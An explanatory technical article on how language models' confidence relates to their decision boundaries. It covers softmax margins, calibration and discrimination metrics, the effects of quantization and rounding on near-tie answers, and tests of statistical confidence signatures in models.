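# Confidence calibration of language models near decision boundaries

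## How a language model chooses an answer, and how its confidence is measured

Confidence calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of every 100 days for which it forecast an 80% chance of rain. The same test applies to a large language model, which generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words.

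A model asked which of two cities has more inhabitants can appropriately be highly confident when one is ten times the size of the other, but it should be much less sure when the populations differ by two per cent. The decision boundary between the two answers is the set of inputs at which both would be equally probable. Does a model's confidence shrink as a question approaches that boundary, and if so, why does it still give some wrong answers with high confidence?

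Besides population, the order in which two cities are mentioned and how famous they are can affect which one a model picks as larger. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare pairs of cities, rivers, mountains and other things. The pairs included both near-ties and clear-cut cases, and the models saw each pair in both orders. Order of mention was the strongest shortcut for all ten models. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to pick. Fame had a smaller effect in the same direction for every model. When the researchers asked for the figures themselves, the models' numbers ranked the pairs better than their direct choices did.

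In at least some models, the choices still partly reflect the cities' true sizes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies pairwise comparisons of 50 US cities and gives each city a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often the model picks one city over the other. The scores followed the logarithm of the real population closely for DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 31B, but only weakly for Qwen 2.5 14B. Both studies examine which city a model picks, but its confidence in that pick depends on the numbers behind the choice.

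### From logits to a choice

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers and compares that list with a learned list for each candidate token. A closer match gives a higher logit.

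Logits can be negative and do not add up to one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

probability of token i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next steps, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials of these logits are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 19.1. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

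The simplest way to get from these probabilities to text is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the 20.2% option appears about one time in five. Either way, the program appends the token to the text and repeats the calculation. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an early choice in greedy decoding can rule out a better sequence later. This problem doesn't arise when the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, which makes multiple-choice questions convenient for studying confidence.

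With only two possible answers the softmax formula becomes very simple. Let a be the logit of the chosen answer and b the logit of the other. The probability of the chosen answer is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), and dividing top and bottom by exp(a) gives

probability of the chosen answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The difference a − b is the margin. It is zero at the decision boundary, where the formula gives 50%. A margin of 0.2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.819), or 55%, and a margin of 2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 88%. The absolute size of the logits does not affect the result, so logits of 30 and 28 give the same 88% as logits of 3 and 1.

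The curve is steepest at the boundary, where each extra 0.1 of margin adds about 2.5 percentage points, and it flattens quickly away from it. A margin of 5 already gives 99.3%, so margins of 5 and 10 give almost the same probability.

The margin between the top two options determines the ratio of their probabilities, but the top option's probability also depends on the other options. In the customer-service example, the margin is 1.15, which would give the leading option 76% if there were only two, but the remaining options reduce it to 63.7%. When two options tie exactly for the lead, each can have any probability up to 50%.

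### Three signals of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways: from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, from how much its answers agree when the same question is repeated, and from the confidence level it outputs when prompted for one.

The answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives. For a multiple-choice question, it comes directly from the logits. For example, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies softmax to the logits of the option tokens alone and uses the probability of the selected option. This requires access to the model's output scores, which many deployed systems do not provide.

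The probability of an open-ended answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with length even when the answer is sound. Twenty tokens at 90% each multiply to about 12%. Researchers often average over tokens to compensate, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, find has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. Averaging also doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer. In an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among the three wordings even if the model gives almost none to any other city.

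Agreement across repeated samples gets around this. The researcher asks the same question several times with sampling switched on, groups the answers by meaning, and looks at how the groups divide. Nakkiran and colleagues take the share of the largest group as the confidence. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a different summary, semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues later refined. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a group gives the probability p of that meaning, and the semantic entropy is

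semantic entropy = − sum of p × log(p) over all meanings

If every sample names the same city, the entropy is zero. If nine samples in ten name one city and the tenth names the other, it is 0.33 (with natural logarithms), and an even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two meanings. These figures use the simple counts in place of the token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version, which they call discrete semantic entropy, performs about as well as the full one. It needs nothing but the text of the answers, so it works on models whose logits are out of reach. (*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) lists it as cluster-assignment entropy.)

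The method requires several runs per question, and its result depends partly on how the answers are grouped by meaning. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the sampled answers agreed on when a television service launched, but some gave the full date and others only the year. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable.

For a one-token answer, drawing samples from the softmax probabilities and counting them only estimates the answer probability, and the estimate is rough near the boundary. A model with a margin of 0.2 gives one city a probability of 55%, but about one in four batches of ten samples will have a majority for the other city.

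More seriously, agreement between answers cannot reveal an error the model makes every time. Ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore records the average token probability alongside the entropy, since a model might in principle repeat a wrong answer while assigning its wording a low probability. This is worth checking, but a low probability may only reflect a choice between phrasings.

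Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in words or as a number. Zhang and colleagues ask for a score from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence) and divide it by ten. This score is easy to collect from any model that can follow the instruction, but it is generated text, and no formula ties it to the logits behind the answer. Across the 30 open models in their study, its correlation with answer probability on individual questions averaged only 0.135.

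Some methods combine these signals. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes one called P(True), in which the model answers and then judges whether its answer is true. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the word "True". This judgement resembles stated confidence, but measuring it requires access to the output probabilities.

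### Calibration and discrimination

Whichever signal a confidence score comes from, it has to be checked against the correct answers. Under the standard definition, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a model is calibrated if the proportion of correct answers among those with confidence p is p. On two-answer questions near the decision boundary, where its margins are close to zero, a calibrated model should therefore be wrong about half the time.

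No finite test contains enough answers at exactly 73.1% confidence to check the definition directly, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Guo and colleagues found that the expected calibration error of image and document classifiers in 2017 was typically between 4% and 10%. Geng and colleagues note that the result depends partly on the width of the confidence bins.

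Because ECE weights each bin by its share of the answers, a low ECE on a mixed test is weak evidence about calibration near a boundary. Suppose a model answers 900 easy questions at 95% confidence and gets 855 right, which is perfect calibration. It then answers 100 near-ties at 55% confidence and gets 35 right, a gap of 20 percentage points. The overall ECE is only 2% (0.1 × 20%), because the near-ties are a tenth of the test.

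The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 80% confidence contributes 0.04 and a wrong one contributes 0.64. Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score the most.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues on open models from 2023, semantic entropy, which groups word sequences by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without that grouping.

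A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. For example, it might get 70 of 100 questions right and give 70% confidence to every answer. Another model with the same score could do the reverse by giving 100% confidence to each right answer and 99% to each wrong one, as in an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026).

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
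|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The other model is badly overconfident, but a user who discarded every answer below 99.5% confidence would remove all the errors and keep all the correct answers. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. Here the constant model gets the better score, so the Brier score is a poor measure for someone who only wants to filter out mistakes.

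AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean point out that how well it can do so depends on how much information the model has for the task. AUROC may therefore be lower on harder questions simply because they are harder, even when the model's confidence uses all the information available.

The most common correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one positive constant, the temperature, usually fitted on a set of questions with known answers. A temperature of 2 halves every margin, so a margin of 2 becomes 1 and 88% confidence becomes 73%, but the order of the logits and the chosen answer stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property in general. With two possible answers,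 the ranking of questions by confidence also stays the same, so AUROC does not change. Because the same temperature applies to every margin, temperature scaling can correct a model that is overconfident throughout, but it cannot correct near-ties without also changing the confidence of answers that are already well calibrated.

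## What it means for an answer to be near a decision boundary

An answer can count as close in three ways. The model's margin may be small, so that a slight change would produce a different answer. The question may be close, as when two cities have almost the same population. Or the wrong answer may resemble the right one, like a date that is one year off. Only a small margin places an answer near the model's decision boundary, and each of the three can occur without the others.

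If two towns hardly appear in a model's training text, the model may give each about a 50% chance of being the larger, even if one has 4,000 inhabitants, the other has 40,000, and their names look nothing alike.

Mount Everest and K2 differ in height by less than 3%, but a model asked which is higher will probably pick Everest by a wide margin, because so many texts call it the highest mountain. A bias can also produce a large margin when the evidence favours neither answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B a task about the sizes of two circles, one above the other. When neither circle had the advantage, the model chose the lower one only about 12.5% of the time, according to the fitted curve, so its decision boundary lay where the evidence already favoured the lower circle.

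An answer can be similar to the correct one without being near a decision boundary. The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and 1067 is only one year off, but historians don't dispute the date, and a model trained on thousands of texts with the correct date will give 1067 almost no probability.

Researchers can choose how close a question's possible answers are to each other, but they have to measure the margin between the probabilities the model assigns to those answers. The model may have given a very low probability to a wrong date that a reader would consider a near miss, and it may have ranked an absurd answer just behind its top choice.

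### The geometry of a single choice

The list of numbers into which a model condenses the text so far is its final hidden state, h. The learned list for each token has the same length and is that token's output vector, w. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products (the dot product, written w · h) gives the token's logit. The margin of answer a over answer b is therefore

margin = w_a · h − w_b · h = (w_a − w_b) · h

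The hidden states for which this is zero form a flat surface, which is the boundary between a and b. The shortest route from h to that surface runs along the direction of w_a − w_b, and each unit of movement along it changes the margin by the length of w_a − w_b. This gives

distance to the boundary = margin / length of (w_a − w_b)

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let w_a be (3, 1) and w_b be (0, −3). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. A hidden state of (0.4, 0.2) gives a margin of 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2, so the model assigns 88% probability to answer a, and the distance to the boundary is 2 / 5 = 0.4.

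Doubling the hidden state h to (0.8, 0.4) doubles the margin to 4 and raises the confidence to 98%, but the answer is still a. The distance to the boundary also doubles, although h has only become longer and its direction is unchanged. Halving the temperature would have the same effect on the probabilities.

Confidence can also differ at the same distance. If the difference between the output vectors of another pair of answers has length 10, a hidden state 0.4 from their boundary has a margin of 4 and a confidence of 98%, compared with 88% at the same distance in the first example. Confidence therefore depends on both the distance and the length of that difference.

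This distance is also measured between hidden states, not between questions, so a single typo could move h a long way, while a complete paraphrase might barely move it.

### Regions for many answers

When there are more than two possible answers, each has a region of hidden states where its logit is the highest, and flat boundaries separate neighbouring regions. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines the decision boundary as where at least two answers tie for the highest probability.

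The nearest decision boundary is not always the one between the chosen answer and the runner-up. Suppose the chosen answer leads the runner-up by 2 and a third option by 2.4, and its output vector differs from theirs by lengths of 5 and 8, respectively. Dividing each lead by the corresponding length gives distances of 0.4 and 0.3, so h has to move less to reach the third option's boundary than the runner-up's.

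Liang and colleagues extend the idea to generated text by treating every possible text as a separate answer. A prompt lies on the boundary if two different texts tie as the most probable response. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, they put the number of regions at about 10 to the power of 169,790.

They then assign each prompt a decision potential:

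decision potential = (log P(most probable text) − log P(second most probable text))²

For a one-token answer, the potential is the square of the margin. A potential of 4 means that the log probabilities differ by 2, so the first text is 7.4 times as probable as the second. Plotting the potential over all prompts gives the surface in the paper's title. The paper proves as a theorem that the boundary is where the surface's height is zero, though this follows almost directly from the definition.

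The hard part is finding the top two texts. The paper's approximation samples texts from the model and uses the two most probable among them. The estimate is exact if the sample contains the model's most probable text and the runner-up. By one theorem, a sample size of about 3.7 divided by the runner-up's probability is enough for a 95% chance of including both. That is about 370 samples if the runner-up has a probability of 1%, and 3.7 million if its probability is one in a million, as it easily can be for a full sentence.

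Another theorem bounds the estimate's error. The bound shrinks with the square root of K but grows with the square of the spread in log probability among the sampled texts. With 10,000 samples and a spread of 10, the bound is about 3 at roughly 95% confidence. Two equally probable texts could then receive an estimated potential of 3, the true value for texts whose probabilities differ by a factor of almost 6.

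Liang and colleagues tested the approximation on Llama 3.2 1B, with prompts from Wikipedia and from datasets used to train assistants. They could not enumerate every possible text, so they used the estimate from 20,000 samples in place of the true value. Estimates from smaller samples converged towards it. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 with 90% confidence. Because the potential is a squared quantity, an error of 64 at the boundary corresponds to a difference of 8 in log probability, or a factor of about 3,000 in probability. An error this large may be acceptable for mapping the high parts of the surface, but it is far too large for locating the boundary.

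The paper uses maps of this kind to study safety training and unlearning. On harmful prompts, the surface was flatter after safety training than before it. When the researchers made a model forget the Harry Potter books, the simplest method left the surface jagged even for unrelated prompts, and continued training on other text reduced the damage. The paper defines nearness for generated text, but its main experiments do not check whether answers with a low potential are wrong more often.

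### Why long answers are harder to place

Treating every text as a separate answer can put a prompt on the decision boundary even when the model strongly favors one answer. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing when the question is the capital of France. If a model gives each of them 48% and "Lyon" 4%, the top two texts tie, so the decision potential is zero and the prompt lies exactly on the boundary, even though the model gives Paris 96% in total.

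When the correct answer can be worded in many ways, the most probable sentence can name the wrong city. If 40 different sentences naming Paris have a probability of 2.4% each and one naming Lyon has 4%, the Lyon sentence is the most probable, although Paris has 96% in total. A low probability for one sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model is uncertain about the answer.

Liang and colleagues regard this as a natural property of their surface, where equivalent wordings occupy adjacent regions. That is reasonable for studying which text a model will produce. But to find out whether two different answers are almost equally likely, researchers first have to group the texts by meaning, as they do when computing semantic entropy.

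A long answer also involves a choice at every token, and each choice has its own boundary. The paper covers this case by treating the prompt and the text written so far as the input and the next token as the answer. The potential is then easy to compute, because the model outputs all the logits. But the margin at a single token isn't enough to tell whether the choice affects the conclusion. A near-tie between two digits in a calculation may decide the conclusion, but one between "so" and "therefore" usually makes no difference.

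### Do answers near the boundary change more easily?

If answers near the boundary are fragile, small disturbances unrelated to the question should change them first. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the chosen token changes exactly when some alternative's logit rises, relative to the chosen token's, by more than the original gap between them. Some concentration of changes near the boundary therefore follows from arithmetic. Experiments are needed to determine how large the disturbances are and whether they also change answers with wide margins.

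Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. It also shifts the logits, which makes it a convenient test. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that 4-bit quantization was more likely to change Llama 2 70B's answers to multiple-choice exam questions when the top two options had similar probabilities.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, provide more detailed figures for two models from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose from fixed options and do not write text. They compared quantized versions with the originals on 31,275 public questions. The original models gave their top option less than 70% on about a sixth of the questions (16% for the smaller model and 18% for the larger one). Most of the changed answers came from this group:

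| Quantized version | Answers changed, 9B | Share from below 70% confidence | Answers changed, 27B | Share from below 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 183 | 100% | 264 | 99% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 374 | 98% | 520 | 97% |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 1,108 | 90% | 1,000 | 89% |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1,426 | 86% | 1,502 | 79% |

The NVFP4 version of the smaller model changed about 24% of the answers below 70% confidence, but only 11 of the 18,125 answers at 90% or more. When one option has at least 90%, no other can have more than 10%, so the margin is at least 2.2. The counts in the table include some changes due to the serving software, since moving the unquantized 27B model to different serving software changed up to 156 answers.

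Many of the answer changes caused by quantization cancelled out. The Q4_K_M version of the larger model turned 436 right answers into wrong ones and 430 wrong answers into right ones, so its accuracy barely changed. It also replaced 134 wrong answers with other wrong answers. The near-equal gains and losses are roughly what one would expect if quantization settles near-ties almost at random, although the balance was less even for NVFP4, where 762 answers got worse and 560 got better.

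*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) also found that near-ties were unstable in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. When the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart, 4-bit quantization changed about half the tokens (47% for LLaDA and 51% for Dream).

The pattern also appears in tests of social bias. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found that, across 50 quantized models, uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same.

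*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) accounts for much of this with a simple model that treats quantization as adding normally distributed noise to each margin. Under this model, an answer with a margin of zero changes half the time. The chance falls to 16% when the margin equals the standard deviation of the noise, and to 2.3% at two standard deviations. The paper tests the model on reward models, which score candidate responses. In all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changes occurred within two standard deviations of the boundary.

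The noise model did worse for language models judging other models' responses, predicting too few changes in two of six settings. With one 4-bit method, Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its verdicts, against a predicted 23.6%, and some of the changed verdicts had margins of three to five standard deviations. A wide margin therefore protects an answer against small random disturbances, but crude compression can change a model in other ways. Crude compression can also bring answers closer to the boundary. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) found that, given identical inputs, a 4-bit model had a smaller average gap between its top two tokens than the 16-bit original.

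### Rounding errors and rewording

Rounding alone can change a generated text. Du and colleagues ran the same models in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently, and always took the most probable token. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, produced different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 maths problems. The rounding errors inside the model were about as large whether or not the texts agreed, but the two groups of problems differed in the gap between the top two tokens.

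That gap was below 0.001 in 30 of the 59 cases at the point where the texts diverged. The researchers attribute the other 29 to errors that had built up earlier in the computation. But 0.001 is a very strict threshold, so some of the 29 may also have been near-ties by any ordinary standard. The researchers estimate that rounding typically shifted the difference between two logits by about 0.037, and with two candidates, a margin of that size gives probabilities of 50.9% and 49.1%.

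Changing one token often altered the rest of the text but not the answer. The two formats gave identical texts for 41 of the 100 problems and the same final number for 58. On programming tasks, the texts from Qwen2.5-3B matched 26% of the time, but the programs had the same outcome on 98% of the problems. Many of the boundaries that a long answer crosses evidently separate different ways of reaching the same result. Sometimes, though, the format changed whether the answer was correct. On 100 maths problems, the same model answered 19 correctly in only one of the two formats, although its overall accuracy was almost the same in both (27% and 28%).

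More precise arithmetic removes most of these differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the computing set-up for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In BF16, more than 90% of the model's solutions to a set of maths problems differed between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format.

Changing the question is a harder test because it can alter the evidence the model receives as well as the arithmetic. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors, and human reviewers checked a sample to confirm that the correct answers had not changed. They tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The heavier edits reduced accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. For every model, correct answers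 were most likely to become wrong if they were in the quarter with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities before the edit.

The edits could also make confidence less trustworthy near the boundary. Among answers to which Qwen3-14B gave 40% to 50% confidence, average confidence was about 46% on both the original and the heavily edited questions, but accuracy fell from 51% on the originals to 34% on the edited versions. The model's overall calibration error hardly changed, because most answers had confidence above this range.

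Spelling mistakes leave most of a sentence intact, so these results may not carry over to full paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports one comparison in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, answered 52.3% of questions correctly in their original wording but only 29.8% correctly in every paraphrase. Rewording can therefore change many answers, but these figures don't show whether the answers that changed had small margins to begin with.

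## Whether a model's margin tracks the strength of the evidence

Answers with small margins change easily, but the margin is a good measure of doubt only if it is also smaller when the evidence for the answer is weaker. Neuroscientists have studied the same question about confidence in people and rats, and their theory makes precise predictions that researchers can test on a language model.

### Statistical decision confidence

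Suppose an observer has to decide which of two lamps is brighter. Call the true difference in brightness Δ, positive if the left lamp is brighter and negative if the right one is. The size of Δ is the evidence strength. The observer perceives only a noisy version of the difference,

d = Δ + noise

and picks the left lamp if d is positive and the right lamp if it is negative. Statistical decision confidence is the probability that this choice is correct, given d. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A Mathematical Framework for Statistical Decision Confidence*, started from this definition and looked for predictions that hold whatever form the noise takes.

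Confidence should grow with |d|, the distance between d and the boundary at zero. The larger this distance, the more noise it would have taken to put d on the wrong side.

This has a surprising consequence for wrong answers. Let the noise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let Δ be positive, so that the answer is right whenever d is positive. Write φ(Δ) for the height of the standard normal curve at Δ and Φ(Δ) for the area under the curve to the left of Δ. Then

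share of right answers = Φ(Δ)

mean |d| on right answers = Δ + φ(Δ) / Φ(Δ)

mean |d| on wrong answers = φ(Δ) / (1 − Φ(Δ)) − Δ

At Δ = 0.5, φ is 0.352 and Φ is 0.691. The mean |d| is therefore 0.5 + 0.352 / 0.691 = 1.01 on right answers and 0.352 / 0.309 − 0.5 = 0.64 on wrong ones. Stronger evidence moves the two averages in opposite directions:

| Evidence strength | Share right | Mean \|d\|, right answers | Mean \|d\|, wrong answers |
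|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

An error at Δ = 2 requires noise below −2. Such noise is rarely far below −2, so d usually ends up just past the boundary. Only about 6% of these errors put d more than 1 past the boundary, compared with 22% of errors at Δ = 0.5. On a graph of |d| against evidence strength, the lines for right and wrong answers start at the same point when evidence strength is zero and spread apart as it increases, which researchers call the folded-X pattern.

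To turn d into a probability, the observer also has to know how common each evidence strength is. If strengths of 0.5 and 2 are equally common, and each lamp is brighter half the time, the average |d| for right answers corresponds to 82% confidence at strength 0.5 and 97% at strength 2. For wrong answers, it corresponds to 72% at strength 0.5 and 63% at strength 2.

### Contrast, size and shape

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's margin behaves like |d|. If it does, they expect four signatures:

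- The model chooses an option more often the more the evidence favours it.
- The logit of one option minus the logit of the other rises steadily as the evidence shifts towards the first option.
- Among questions with the same evidence strength, answers with larger margins are right more often.
- As the evidence gets stronger, the margin rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones.

Almost any score that roughly follows the evidence will pass the tests on choices and logit differences. The researchers consider the test at equal strength and the folded-X much stricter, because a score that mixes in irrelevant information can fail them.

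Both stricter tests require noise, which these models lack in the usual sense because they produce the same logits whenever they receive the same image. The researchers therefore made many images with the same evidence strength but different irrelevant details. If those details affect the model slightly, d varies from image to image, much as a person's impression varies slightly from glance to glance.

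Three tasks used simple pictures. In the contrast task, the model saw two patches of random visual noise side by side and had to pick the one with higher contrast. Every image had a new noise pattern, and the letters for left and right were swapped in half the trials. The size task showed two circles, one above the other, with small random shifts in position. In the shape task, the model had to call a single shape angular or round, and the shapes ranged from a square to a circle. No objective line separates angular from round, so the researchers measured the strength of the evidence as the distance from the point where each model switched between the two words. A "right" answer in this task is one consistent with the model's own boundary.

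Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures on all three tasks. On the contrast task, evidence strength alone separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.864. The margin alone reached 0.907, and the two together reached 0.926. Images of equal evidence strength evidently differ in other ways that affect whether the model answers correctly, and the margin reflects those differences.

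The researchers repeated the tests on Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3. In all nine combinations of model and task that they analysed, answers with larger margins were more often correct at equal evidence strength. Eight of the nine also showed the folded-X. They excluded Gemma 4's size task because a strong bias had reduced its accuracy to 51%.

Each slope below is the change in average margin per unit of evidence. Units differ between tasks, and the scale of the logits differs between models, so only the signs are comparable across rows.

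| Model and task | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | +48.74 | flat |
| Gemma 3 12B, shape | +58.77 | −34.62 |
| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | +58.51 | −12.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B, shape | +150.94 | −34.55 |

The largest difference in contrast was about 0.4. Over that range, Qwen's slopes imply that the average margin rises by about 3.2 for right answers and falls by about 0.4 for wrong ones. The calculation with normal noise also gives a much smaller fall than rise. The only exception to the folded-X pattern was Gemma 3 on contrast, where the margin on wrong answers stayed level. Kumaran and colleagues treat this result as neutral because that margin did not rise.

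A constant bias can produce both of the stricter signatures without any noise. Suppose a model picks the lower circle only if its size advantage exceeds 0.08, which is about where Qwen's boundary lay. When the lower circle's advantage is 0.05, the model is wrong and 0.03 from its boundary. When the advantage is 0.07, the model is still wrong but only 0.01 from its boundary. The margin on wrong answers therefore falls as the evidence gets stronger. If the upper circle instead has an advantage of 0.05, the model is right and 0.13 from its boundary, so at equal strength the right answer has the larger margin.

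Qwen's boundary for contrast was only 0.02 from the true one, so the contrast results are better evidence than the size results. For Gemma 3, whose bias on size was even larger than Qwen's, the researchers repeated the equal-strength test with distances measured from the model's own boundary. The margin still predicted which answers were right.

Gemini Flash 3 required a different method because it is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. There is no clear margin until it commits to an answer, and once it has written the answer, the logits are so lopsided that the margin is barely informative. The researchers cut the written reasoning off at 90% of its length and asked for the answer then. Accuracy at the cut did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning. On the contrast task, the margin at the cut rose with evidence strength when the answer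 was right and fell with it when the answer was wrong. This was the only simple picture task on which they tested a reasoning model, and the margin at 90% may differ from the one behind the final answer.

### City populations from memory

In the picture tasks, the picture contains all the evidence the model needs. To test knowledge from training, Kumaran and colleagues gave Qwen 50,000 pairs of cities with more than a million inhabitants each and asked which city in each pair had the higher population. They measured the evidence as the base-2 logarithm of the population ratio, so a city with twice the other's population has an advantage of 1.

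Qwen answered only 61.8% of the questions correctly. It chose option A 65.4% of the time, and the fitted curve gave the two options equal probability when city A had about 58% of city B's population. The true population ratio predicted individual choices poorly, but the average logit difference rose roughly in line with it.

The stricter signatures appeared here too. At similar population ratios, the odds of a right answer rose by 36% for each unit of margin (odds ratio 1.36). With each doubling of the population ratio, the average margin rose by 0.30 on right answers and fell by 0.15 on wrong ones. Gemma 3, which saw the pairs in both orders, was right 60.5% of the time. Its average margin rose by 0.68 per doubling on right answers and fell by 0.59 on wrong ones.

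Qwen was biased toward option A, which could explain part of its result. Gemma 3's boundary was closer to the true one than Qwen's, but its folded-X was sharper, so bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The effect is real but of little practical use. The margin's AUROC was 0.59 in both models, not much better than chance. A user who checked only the comparisons with small margins would miss many of the errors.

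People show the same pattern on a similar task. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, collected confidence ratings from people on perceptual and knowledge questions, including which of two countries had the larger population. As the ratio between the two populations grew, confidence rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones.

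A model's stated confidence need not follow its margin. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a set of 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan, 87 times each, and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100%. They ran the tests in December 2025, when GPT-4 was already old. On questions with four options, its stated confidence averaged 99% when it was wrong and 96% when it was right. The folded-X was distorted, by an amount that depended on the question format. The study measured difficulty by how often the answers were right, with no independent measure of the evidence, so the comparison with the city task is loose. The human participants' pattern was also imperfect, since their confidence in wrong answers rose again on the easiest questions.

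### Blurred scenes

The folded-X disappeared when the questions required more reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen and Gemini computer-generated scenes of coloured objects from CLEVR, a standard test of visual reasoning. Some questions asked whether two groups contained the same number of objects, and others whether a certain kind of object was present. They blurred the images to make the questions harder. Accuracy was between 72% and 76%.

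| Model and question | AUROC, blur alone | AUROC, blur and margin | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, counting | 0.666 | 0.726 | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Gemini Flash 3, counting | 0.632 | 0.703 | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, presence | 0.774 | 0.825 | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Gemini Flash 3, presence | 0.673 | 0.703 | +0.62 | +0.14 |

Each slope is the change in margin when image sharpness increases by one standard deviation. In all four cases, the margin helped predict which answers were right, even after the researchers controlled for the number of objects, their colours and how crowded the scene was. The margin rose with sharpness on right answers, but on wrong answers it rose only slightly for Qwen on counting questions, and the researchers describe the other wrong-answer slopes as roughly flat.

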